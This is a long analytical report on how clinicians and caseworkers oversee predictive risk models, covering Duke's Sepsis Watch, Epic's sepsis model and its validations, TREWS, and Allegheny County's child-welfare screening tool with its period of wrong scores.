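For three months before launch, the model ran on live data, but its scores were not routinely used in care. The first four people with access were clinicians who had helped design the system, and they were told to contact a patient's doctors if they saw someone who needed immediate help. During this silent period, the team reconciled changes in the hospital's data format, with clinicians checking the result, and tested the whole process from patient record to screen.

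The team also chose the alert threshold, considering staffing as well as accuracy. It agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, 72 hours after the event, to check that the threshold was sensible. Reviewing patients the model has flagged is a good way to find false alarms, but it cannot identify patients the model has missed.

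Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018, and its first user was a nurse who had helped to design it. The application runs on a tablet and shows every patient in the emergency department as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium and red for high (a score above 60%). A black card means that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, which a separate program checks every five minutes. The nurse belonged to the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, and during the pilot phoned the attending physician about every red and black card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a treatment page and followed up on the remaining items in the treatment bundle. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

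A physician could reject any alert by saying no on the telephone. London's controllers lost that kind of power on the day their dispatch system went fully live. The second version of Sepsis Watch also improved the display. In the first version, patients could be in a "snooze" state that kept them off the screen for 12 hours. The designers, who met the nurses repeatedly, removed this state so that every patient stayed in view.

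The way the team described the system to staff fits less well with informed oversight. The team worried about seeming to intrude on physicians' authority, so it called Sepsis Watch a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" with staff. That may have eased the launch, but it probably did not help anyone learn what kinds of faults to expect.

### Seven red cards a day

The developers measured accuracy mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.882 on a held-out fifth of the stays from October 2014 to December 2015, and 0.943 on emergency visits from March to August 2018. The increase may reflect a different mix of patients rather than a better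 model. The hospital admitted fewer than half of the emergency patients in the second period, and a septic patient is presumably easier to tell from someone with a minor injury than from another inpatient.

A nurse also needs to know how often a red card is right. At the 60% threshold the positive predictive value was 20%, meaning that only a fifth of the patients who scored above 60% developed sepsis. The score is therefore not a probability in the ordinary sense, and a nurse who read it as one would badly overestimate the danger. This is a good argument for showing colours instead of numbers.

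On an average day about seven patients were at high risk. Of these,

7 × 0.20 = 1.4 would develop sepsis, and 7 × 0.80 = 5.6 would not.

The nurses handed over the tablet every 12 hours, so each nurse would see three or four red cards in a shift, with fewer than one true case among them on average. In a week the nurses would make about 49 of these calls and be right in about ten. If patients develop sepsis independently of one another, then on about one day in five none of that day's seven red-card patients would develop it (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

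This rate of false alerts may be acceptable, because a call takes a few minutes and a patient with untreated sepsis can die. But when most alerts are false, a nurse will find it hard to notice that the model is getting worse. If its positive predictive value fell from 20% to 10%, a nurse who saw 35 red cards over ten shifts would expect three or four true cases instead of seven, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The drop would be clear if someone pooled all the nurses' results over a month, when true cases would fall from about 42 to 21.

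The deep learning model also accounted for only part of the nurses' work. About 14 patients a day met the fixed criteria for sepsis. If each of them led to a call, two-thirds of the calls were about patients identified by a written rule that anyone could look up.

### A label, a committee and a safety board

Clinicians and developers designed a one-page sheet called Model Facts, based partly on the label of a prescription drug. It lists both AUROC figures, with "TBD" for performance in live use. According to the sheet, the model identifies patients for further assessment and is not a diagnostic test. Staff should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers did not train or test it there. Its accuracy for a second episode of sepsis during a long stay is also uncertain. The sheet also states that the model is not interpretable and gives no reasons for a high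 score. Other hospitals should test it on their own data first, as Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did at Summa Health in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*.

The sheet's warnings end with two conditions for discontinuing the model. One is that its performance deteriorates because the data or the patients have changed, and the other is that clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it. The second condition lets domain users call for a halt without first proving that anything is wrong. Its effect in practice would depend on who had to respond, which the sheet does not specify. The sheet also gives no threshold for deterioration. According to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, a federal rule that cited the sheet's format required electronic health record vendors, from January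 2025, to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distribute.

During the pilot, a governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders met every month, and rapid response nurses and emergency physicians also attended. The committee approved all changes. For example, it had nurses call the patient's own nurse directly when treatment was falling behind, instead of calling a charge nurse who was supposed to pass the message on. Members also discussed individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed.

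However, the first of the committee's four goals was to promote use of the application. Its weekly reports gave the number of new patients on the screen, how long they stayed on the first page and what share of those under treatment received each part of the bundle on time. None of these measures counted patients with sepsis whom the model failed to flag. The committee could tell from the reports whether staff were acting on the alerts, but it would have to learn about missed patients from individual cases.

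A data safety monitoring board oversaw safety and efficacy. Sendak and colleagues call the board external. It was separate from the development team but not entirely from the hospital, since its members included senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer, whom the team had consulted when it arranged the nurses' new duties. Before the launch, the clinical team had set targets for improvement and talked candidly about turning the system off if it missed them.

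The developers also monitored the system, using a 55-inch screen in their office that showed the live application beside summaries of the model's output. The system was available for 99.34% of the six-month pilot, with about 29 hours of interruptions, and the data once stopped updating. Developers are better placed to catch this fault, because a nurse can mistake a frozen screen for an evening with few new cases.

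### What 15 clinicians made of it

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. Their leaders invited them to participate in the interviews, and three of the nurses and one of the physicians had taken part in the system's development. Five of the study's authors are named inventors of the model. Duke has licensed it to a company in which they hold no equity. If these circumstances biased the answers, they probably made them more favourable.

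The nurses mostly trusted the model. They thought it was more accurate than the hospital's earlier warning score, and one had seen flagged patients turn up later in the cardiac intensive care unit. The physicians trusted it less. They complained about false alarms and about calls that interrupted them with no new information. One recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Both nurses and physicians said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid.

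The nurses may have trusted the system more because more of them had helped to build it, but 15 people are too few to separate this explanation from others. The nurses used the application directly, whereas physicians mainly dealt with it through phone calls. The nurses also received data on the programme's success from the implementation team. The two groups also came across different errors. A nurse at the screen concentrates on patients the model has flagged, and may later hear that some of them became very ill. A physician at the bedside also treats patients the model has not flagged, so the physicians, who trusted the system less, were better placed to see what it missed.

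Several physicians asked for feedback on sepsis cases that they had missed and the model had caught. Sandhu suggests that this feedback would make clinicians more willing to accept such models, but also warns that too much trust leads to over-reliance. Telling the nurses about patients the model had missed would be at least as useful for oversight, though it would be unlikely to have the same effect on trust.

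Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why a patient's score was high, and the nurses had no way of knowing. Many nurses began reading the patient's chart before they called, so that they could present a fuller picture. The practice was unplanned, and Sendak and colleagues see it as a new form of expertise. They conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even if model outputs do not. Reading the chart was useful as a second look at the patient, but it was an unreliable way to explain the score, because a nurse who searches a sick patient's chart for signs of infection will often find some, whether or not they affected the model.

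The nurses' check was also limited by some nurses' reluctance to challenge physicians. One nurse said she would not argue with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient while she was looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to press physicians she did not work with and who did not know her.

### One physician's theory about blood cultures

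One emergency physician told Sandhu, "Blood cultures seem to weigh very heavily in the algorithm." Whenever this physician ordered them, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. The physician reasoned that ordering cultures showed some concern about infection, but not enough to start the full sepsis bundle. If this theory was right, the alerts reflected a suspicion the physician had already had an hour earlier.

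The physician had no access to the model but correctly guessed something about the kind of evidence it uses. Its inputs include actions clinicians take when they suspect sepsis. Sendak and colleagues give antibiotics and lactate tests as examples, and explain that including such actions improved the model's performance.

Yet the same pattern could have other causes. Physicians order blood cultures for patients with a fever and a fast pulse, and the model may have been responding to those signs. The call may also have had nothing to do with the model, since nurses also telephoned about patients who met the fixed criteria, and computable definitions of sepsis often treat a blood culture order as evidence of suspected infection. Memory also plays a part, because an order that leads to an annoying call is easier to remember than one that does not.

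To find out how much culture orders affect the scores, a developer could delete them from a few hundred stored records, run the model again and see how far the scores fell. Even a count of how many orders did and did not lead to calls would help. Neither method requires looking inside the network, but the physician could not use either one during a shift. The physician had no way to experiment on the model, and a monthly committee of clinicians and developers would have been a good place to ask for one.

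A clinician, however, was better able to see why the pattern mattered. A statistician might simply welcome the finding that culture orders help to predict sepsis, but the physician knew that doctors order cultures after they already suspect it, so a warning that depends on the order has little value. The same weakness could inflate the published accuracy figures. If a score rises once staff have begun to investigate or treat a patient, and the patient meets the formal criteria two hours later, the evaluation counts this as an early prediction even though the physician suspected sepsis before the score rose. SEP-1 makes this more likely by rewarding early treatment.

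The alerts could also create a feedback loop. Sandhu found that physicians who distrusted an alert still paid closer attention to the patient or ordered tests sooner. If the model treats new tests as signs of sepsis, a false alarm may raise the patient's next score. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with retraining, since the alerts change what clinicians do and therefore the records a later model would learn from.

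### Trust and the detection of errors

Sendak and colleagues define trust as a belief that the system is appropriate and accurate, but people can trust a faulty system or distrust a good one. The paper's most relevant observation is that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then recalibrated. This would be encouraging if they had learned to spot the model's errors, but they may simply have grown tired of the phone calls. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often clinicians were right to accept or reject an alert before and after the change.

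Applying the three tests to different failures gives a mixed result:

| Failure | Visible | Recognised | Stoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes, as a red card | Usually, once a physician assesses the patient | Yes, the physician declines to treat |
| Alert that repeats the physician's own suspicion | Yes, to the physician | By at least one physician | Only by changing the model or the calling rule |
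| Patient whom the model does not flag | Not as an alert | If a physician suspects sepsis anyway, or when the patient gets worse | Yes, if there is still time |
| Correct alert that a physician rejects | Yes, to nurse and physician | A nurse may have doubts | Seldom, because nurses defer |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | Only in pooled results | By whoever analyses them | Yes, by the committee |

Duke's arrangements work best against false alarms, which a physician can dismiss in a minute. Missing a patient with sepsis is more dangerous, and the main safeguard against that is the physician's own alertness, which the hospital had before the model. Sepsis Watch could make physicians less alert if they came to wait for its nurses to call, but it could equally make them more alert. One physician told Sandhu that they were more conscious of sepsis because the nurses might call at any moment.

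Patients were not directly involved in developing Sepsis Watch. The team thought that the ethics board's review and the ordinary relationship between patients and emergency staff represented patients' interests.

Involving users clearly improved the choice of problem, the alert threshold and the nurses' routine. There is much less evidence that it helped find faults in the model, because the post-launch changes described in the Duke papers concern the workflow and the display. Explanations of the model might have been no better at revealing faults, since the common explanation tools have a poor record. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether involvement helps clinicians catch the model's errors. They could give clinicians past cases, some with badly wrong scores, and compare how many errors were caught by those who had helped develop the system and by colleagues who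 had not.

### Whether patients did better

If Sepsis Watch demonstrably saved lives, its opacity would matter less. Before the launch, the team registered a clinical trial (NCT03655626) with completion of the treatment bundle as the primary outcome and deaths in hospital among the secondary ones. They considered randomising patients but worried that a small, intensively trained group of nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison group, so they decided to compare the periods before and after the launch. Copies of the registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, at Trials.co and ClinicalTrials.Veeva list the trial as completed with 32,003 patients but include no results, and Duke does not appear to have published any elsewhere.

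Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* cites Medicare findings that three-hour bundle compliance during the pilot was twice the average of the previous two years. This must be a different measure from the one in the team's own paper, where 50.9% of patients received all three items before the launch, since doubling that would give 101.8%. Hospitals report SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure, from a sample of charts that staff review by hand, so its starting point could well have been lower. Other factors may also have contributed to the improvement. Medicare was moving towards publishing each hospital's score, and Duke had scored poorly, so it had good reason to improve with or without a new model.

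More recent figures are also hard to assess. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports an 89% rise in compliance since 2018 and a 27% fall in observed-to-expected mortality, in a summary that gives no method. HIMSS, a health technology association, credits the programme with a 31% fall in sepsis mortality. Observed-to-expected mortality compares actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts from how ill the patients were. It falls when fewer patients die, but it can also fall when staff record illnesses more fully, because that raises the expected number.

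Some of the literature overstates the Duke study's findings. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, reports that the system improved bundle compliance. But its figures, 62.16% for antibiotics and 89.83% for blood cultures, are from before the launch, and the Duke study has no compliance figures from after the launch.

Other hospitals have published an evaluation. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 septic patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego adopted a model called COMPOSER. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). Other changes at those hospitals may have contributed, but outsiders can examine the comparison. COMPOSER also returns "I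 don't know" when a patient is unlike any in its training data. A nurse can act on that warning without knowing how the network works.

Even if bundle compliance really doubled, that would not show that more of Duke's patients survived. Sandhu cites studies that associate sepsis bundles with lower mortality, but patients who get the whole bundle on time may differ from those who do not. For instance, their sepsis may have been easier to recognise. Physician's Weekly describes a study of more than 50,000 patients at 11 hospitals affiliated with the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2013 and 2017, a period that spans the introduction of SEP-1 in 2015. After the measure came in, staff checked lactate about 50% more often and gave broad-spectrum antibiotics about 10% more often, but deaths did not change significantly. 2 Minute Medicine's *Sepsis performance measure implementation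 not associated with clinical outcomes improvement* (2021), which appears to describe the same study, reports that mortality rose by 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.1).

Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed research up to November 2024 on whether introducing SEP-1 or complying with it reduces deaths from sepsis. Ford doubted that compliance does. Prompt antibiotics may still save a patient who would otherwise have waited for hours. But compliance is a poor proxy for survival and can encourage overtreatment, so the Duke trial also planned to track antibiotic use.

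The clinicians at Duke aligned both their definition of sepsis and their main outcome with SEP-1. This was understandable in 2016, when their hospital was scoring badly on it, and it gave everyone on the project a common goal. Medicare has since made SEP-1 part of the programme that ties hospital payments to performance, so a hospital can now gain financially from better compliance whether or not more of its patients survive.

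## Sepsis models used far from their developers

A nurse at Duke who doubted Sepsis Watch could raise this at a monthly meeting with the people who ran the project. Staff at a hospital that buys its sepsis model from a software company don't have that access to the developers. They also did not choose what the model predicts or which records it was trained on. They can oversee the model only through their own experience with its alerts, or through colleagues who measure how well it works on local patients.

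### The Epic Sepsis Model and the Michigan study

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, built from about 405,000 patient encounters. Hospitals could turn it on inside software they already had. By mid-2021 the model had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it without verifying its advertised accuracy, according to a STAT article excerpted in KFF Health News' *Popular Sepsis-Predicting Algorithm Not As Accurate As Touted, Study Finds*.

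The model was a penalised logistic regression, much simpler than Duke's neural network. It multiplied each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a risk score, which it updated every 15 minutes. During training, a penalty kept the weights small so that the model would not fit chance patterns in the data.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues reported what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC, the measure that the Duke team called AUROC, was 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.63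 means that the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one only 63% of the time. Some news reports misleadingly called the AUC an accuracy rate. A program that never raised an alert would have been accurate for 93% of the Michigan stays without identifying a single septic patient.

The AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. At the threshold Michigan used, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 septic patients. Of those, 60% still received timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves roughly 680 whom neither the model nor the clinicians caught in time. The model flagged another 183 septic patients whose antibiotics were late, so it found about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert.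 Some reports put this share at 7%, but that is the 183 as a proportion of all septic patients. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to reach each of the 183.

### The dispute over definitions and tuning

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped lead the study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores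 that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, only that its definition was not the one that matters to a hospital or its patients. Epic's customers adopted the company's definition, whereas Duke's clinicians had chosen their own at the start of their project.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team but not attending physicians. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

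The argument about the threshold is partly right, because a higher one would have reduced false alarms. But the model would then have missed more than two-thirds of septic patients, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. The threshold of six was within Epic's suggested range, and many other institutions alerted at 5 or 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The argument about tuning is stronger, since the results came from a single health system. When researchers later compared hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Some hospitals also told STAT that their patients benefited after they refined the model, although this took at least a year, according to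 Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

Some evidence also suggests that Epic's system could help patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomised trial in its emergency department, sending alerts to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians. Patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if its alerts bring a pharmacist and a physician sooner to patients who need treatment.

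### What clinicians could see

Employees who used the tool at several major health systems told STAT that it routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. STAT published this in July 2021, a month after the Michigan results, so it is hard to know how early they had noticed these problems or whom they had told. Becker's Hospital Review also reported that Epic gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, which would not have made managers more willing to hear complaints.

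The more serious failure, not alerting staff to patients who had sepsis, was hard to notice on the ward. If a missed patient got antibiotics in time anyway, no one had reason to ask why there had been no alert. Even when treatment was late, staff had a very sick patient and many other possible explanations for the delay, and few would think to look up the earlier scores.

Clinicians could easily see false alarms but could learn little from them about the model's quality, because most alerts from good sepsis models are also false. In later tests at Michigan, a better version of Epic's model caught 60% of septic patients, up from 33%, but 13% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12% before. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but a nurse answering the alerts could hardly have told the two versions apart.

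Many of the correct alerts came after a physician had already ordered a blood culture, which probably made the model look better than it was. One emergency physician at Duke suspected this pattern in Sepsis Watch but could not test for it. Researchers in Michigan tested for it in Epic's model, using stored scores for 77,000 adults (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. That figure fell to 62% when the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

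The researchers could do this without examining the model's internals, because the scores already existed and they only had to discard those that came too late to be useful. The internals had apparently been available all along, since Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and all the inputs. A logistic regression with a published formula is about as transparent as a trained model can be, yet hundreds of hospitals used this one for years before anyone published an independent test. A physician who read the inputs might well have asked why an early warning should depend on antibiotics that a colleague had already prescribed, but would still have needed thousands of timestamped records to find out how much this mattered.

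Singh had both kinds of knowledge, which is unusual, and also had a mandate. Healthcare Innovation, citing Wired, reports that Singh became curious about vendors' models after being asked to chair a committee overseeing machine learning at the university's health system. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that hospitals should support data scientists in doing such evaluations, much as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

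### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A hospital can refit the model to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had refitted it first. To compare the systems, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of septic patients at each one.

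| Health system | Threshold | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its scores therefore seem to reflect much more than the staff's own suspicions.

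The thresholds are the study's best argument for local validation. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and perhaps far fewer, with no warning on the screen. The last column also matters to nurses, because anyone watching the screen needs to know that a new arrival without a blood count has no meaningful score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan the model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all septic patients.

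The researchers could also overlook cases of sepsis. Their definition required a culture and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated would not count as a miss. Finding such patients takes physicians who are willing to read charts.

A high AUC can also be a poor guide to clinicians' experience of the alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version without local refitting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They first evaluated it in the usual way, using each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. But clinicians cannot know in advance which eight hours will precede onset. When the researchers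 judged scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silences a later correct one. In the four-system study, a similar analysis with a 12-hour window gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so the Boston figures may be partly due to the lack of refitting or to details of the method.

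A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic fairly objected that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and said it advises customers to validate the models locally.

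*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* measured whether patients did better, which the meta-analysis and the four-system study did not. It covers one health system that began showing clinicians the scores from Epic's model in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with 1.82% expected from models trained on the earlier period. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. The fall in deaths looks too large for sepsis alerts alone to explain. Deaths were a third lower than expected, and sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death. They may also have helped other deteriorating patients, but more likely something else changed or the expected figure was too high.

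### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Valan and colleagues tested Duke's model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 involving 101,584 patients at four emergency departments. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, much the same as on emergency visits at Duke. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* notes that accuracy varied little with patients' ethnicity. The area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.177 and 0.252. This measure is roughly the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so most alerts would still be false.

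This result weakens one argument for participation. Sepsis Watch might have worked at Duke because clinicians there helped to build it, or because the developers had good data and tested the model thoroughly. Summa's clinicians had no part in the original design, yet the model ranked their patients just as well. Participation at Duke may still have helped, because the model relies on the Duke clinicians' definition of sepsis and choice of data wherever it is used. But a hospital can evidently receive an accurate model without taking part in its development.

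Summa could not import the experience of Duke's staff, such as the nurses' habit of reading the chart before they telephoned. Reading Duke's one-page label can alert new users to the model's limits but doesn't give nurses practice in disagreeing with the model. The Summa study used past records, and several of the Duke developers were among its authors, so it doesn't show how well Summa's own staff would notice a fault.

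### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Users can also gain this kind of experience after a model arrives, at least if its developers come with it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians trusted it anyway because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, because colleagues or department heads recommended it, or because they knew how its developers had validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation looked "like the patients that I'm treating".

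To explain each alert, the screen put a star next to the measurements that had most influenced it. Clinicians seldom had time for such features and did not think understanding the logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

However, they had more influence than Epic's customers typically had. The deployment team attended staff meetings, answered questions about design choices and let clinicians adjust the display and the alert's sensitivity. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This reduced the possible warning time but let physicians check the alert at the bedside. In terms of the three tests, the change made false alarms easier to recognise, although a purely statistical evaluation would probably have counted the delay as a loss.

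As evidence about oversight, the interviews have the same weakness as those at Duke, because participants were asked about trust and not about errors caught. All the participants had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, and the authors' affiliations include the company Bayesian Health. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Across five hospitals, staff recorded a judgement on 89% of the system's alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. That response rate is impressive, but the system's sensitivity was 82%, and staff had no alerts to judge for the patients it missed.

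### What local validation can replace

Local validation can do several tasks that Duke gave partly to its clinicians, and it does some of them better. It can show whether a model works on a hospital's own patients, which threshold suits them, and how many patients the model misses, which even an expert nurse can't count during a shift. A hospital would learn more about the model's accuracy from a competent analyst with all the scores than from a committee of clinicians with no data.

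But the analyst has to know what to measure. An ordinary validation of Epic's first model, over the whole hospital stay, would have produced a reassuring 87%. The researchers got 53% because they understood that a blood culture order means somebody already suspects sepsis. Analysts need similar knowledge of hospital work to decide what counts as sepsis, how early an alert must come to be useful, and whether a physician will be able to check it. Clinicians can contribute this knowledge without having helped to build the model, provided they take part in designing the validation.

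Validation also does not give anyone the power to act on the result. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of Epic's model without showing clinicians the scores, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

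## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

None of the hospital studies measured how often users noticed that a particular score was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to measure this. For about a year and a half, staff deciding which families to investigate for child neglect saw some incorrect risk scores.

### The tool and its users

Teachers, relatives, neighbours and others call the county's hotline when they are worried about a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate less urgent reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. They either "screen in" the report, which sends a caseworker to the family, or "screen out" the report without an investigation. An investigation may bring the family help, but it may also end with the child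 in foster care.

A call screener takes each report, looks up the people involved in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also shown both of them a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two models trained on past reports. One estimated how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more made screening in "mandatory", although a supervisor could override this by documenting the reasons.

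The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicts only removal from the home. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. However, the department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". These differ because a child can suffer harm without a judge hearing of it, and some children enter foster care for reasons other than harm.

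### Who had a say in the design

County leaders started the project in 2014 and chose a research team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. More than a year before the launch, the leaders and researchers explained a prototype to families with experience of the child welfare system and heard their concerns. The families' role, as affected people, was limited to consultation. The county also commissioned an ethical review and two outside evaluations.

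The county's account of this process does not mention call screeners helping to choose the prediction target or the threshold for mandatory screening. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes an evaluation after the launch that asked screeners how easy the tool was to use, whether its thermometer-style display was useful and what concerns they had. The second version of the model also takes the type of allegation into account because staff wanted it to.

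The county deliberately told call workers little about how the tool worked. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew more would enter data to get the score they wanted. The call workers had considerable power over individual decisions but little part in the tool's development, which makes them a useful contrast to the nurses at Duke.

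### A year and a half of wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model's inputs. They sometimes returned zero when they should not have, so the calculation could omit a family's earlier contact with the child welfare system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used recalculated scores to find out what staff should have seen. For most reports, the displayed and corrected scores were equal or close.

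The researchers left out reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike, whatever the corrected score was. They did not:

| Reports | Share screened in |
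|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| All reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Among reports that should have been mandatory, staff screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. They also seem to have chosen well which reports to screen in. When they screened in a report whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. The caseworkers who visit families do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

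Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high, which can send an investigator to a family for no good reason. They showed no clear tendency to correct these scores except in the highest range, and even there they screened in 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of those investigations were no doubt justified, because the correct score could be just below the threshold.

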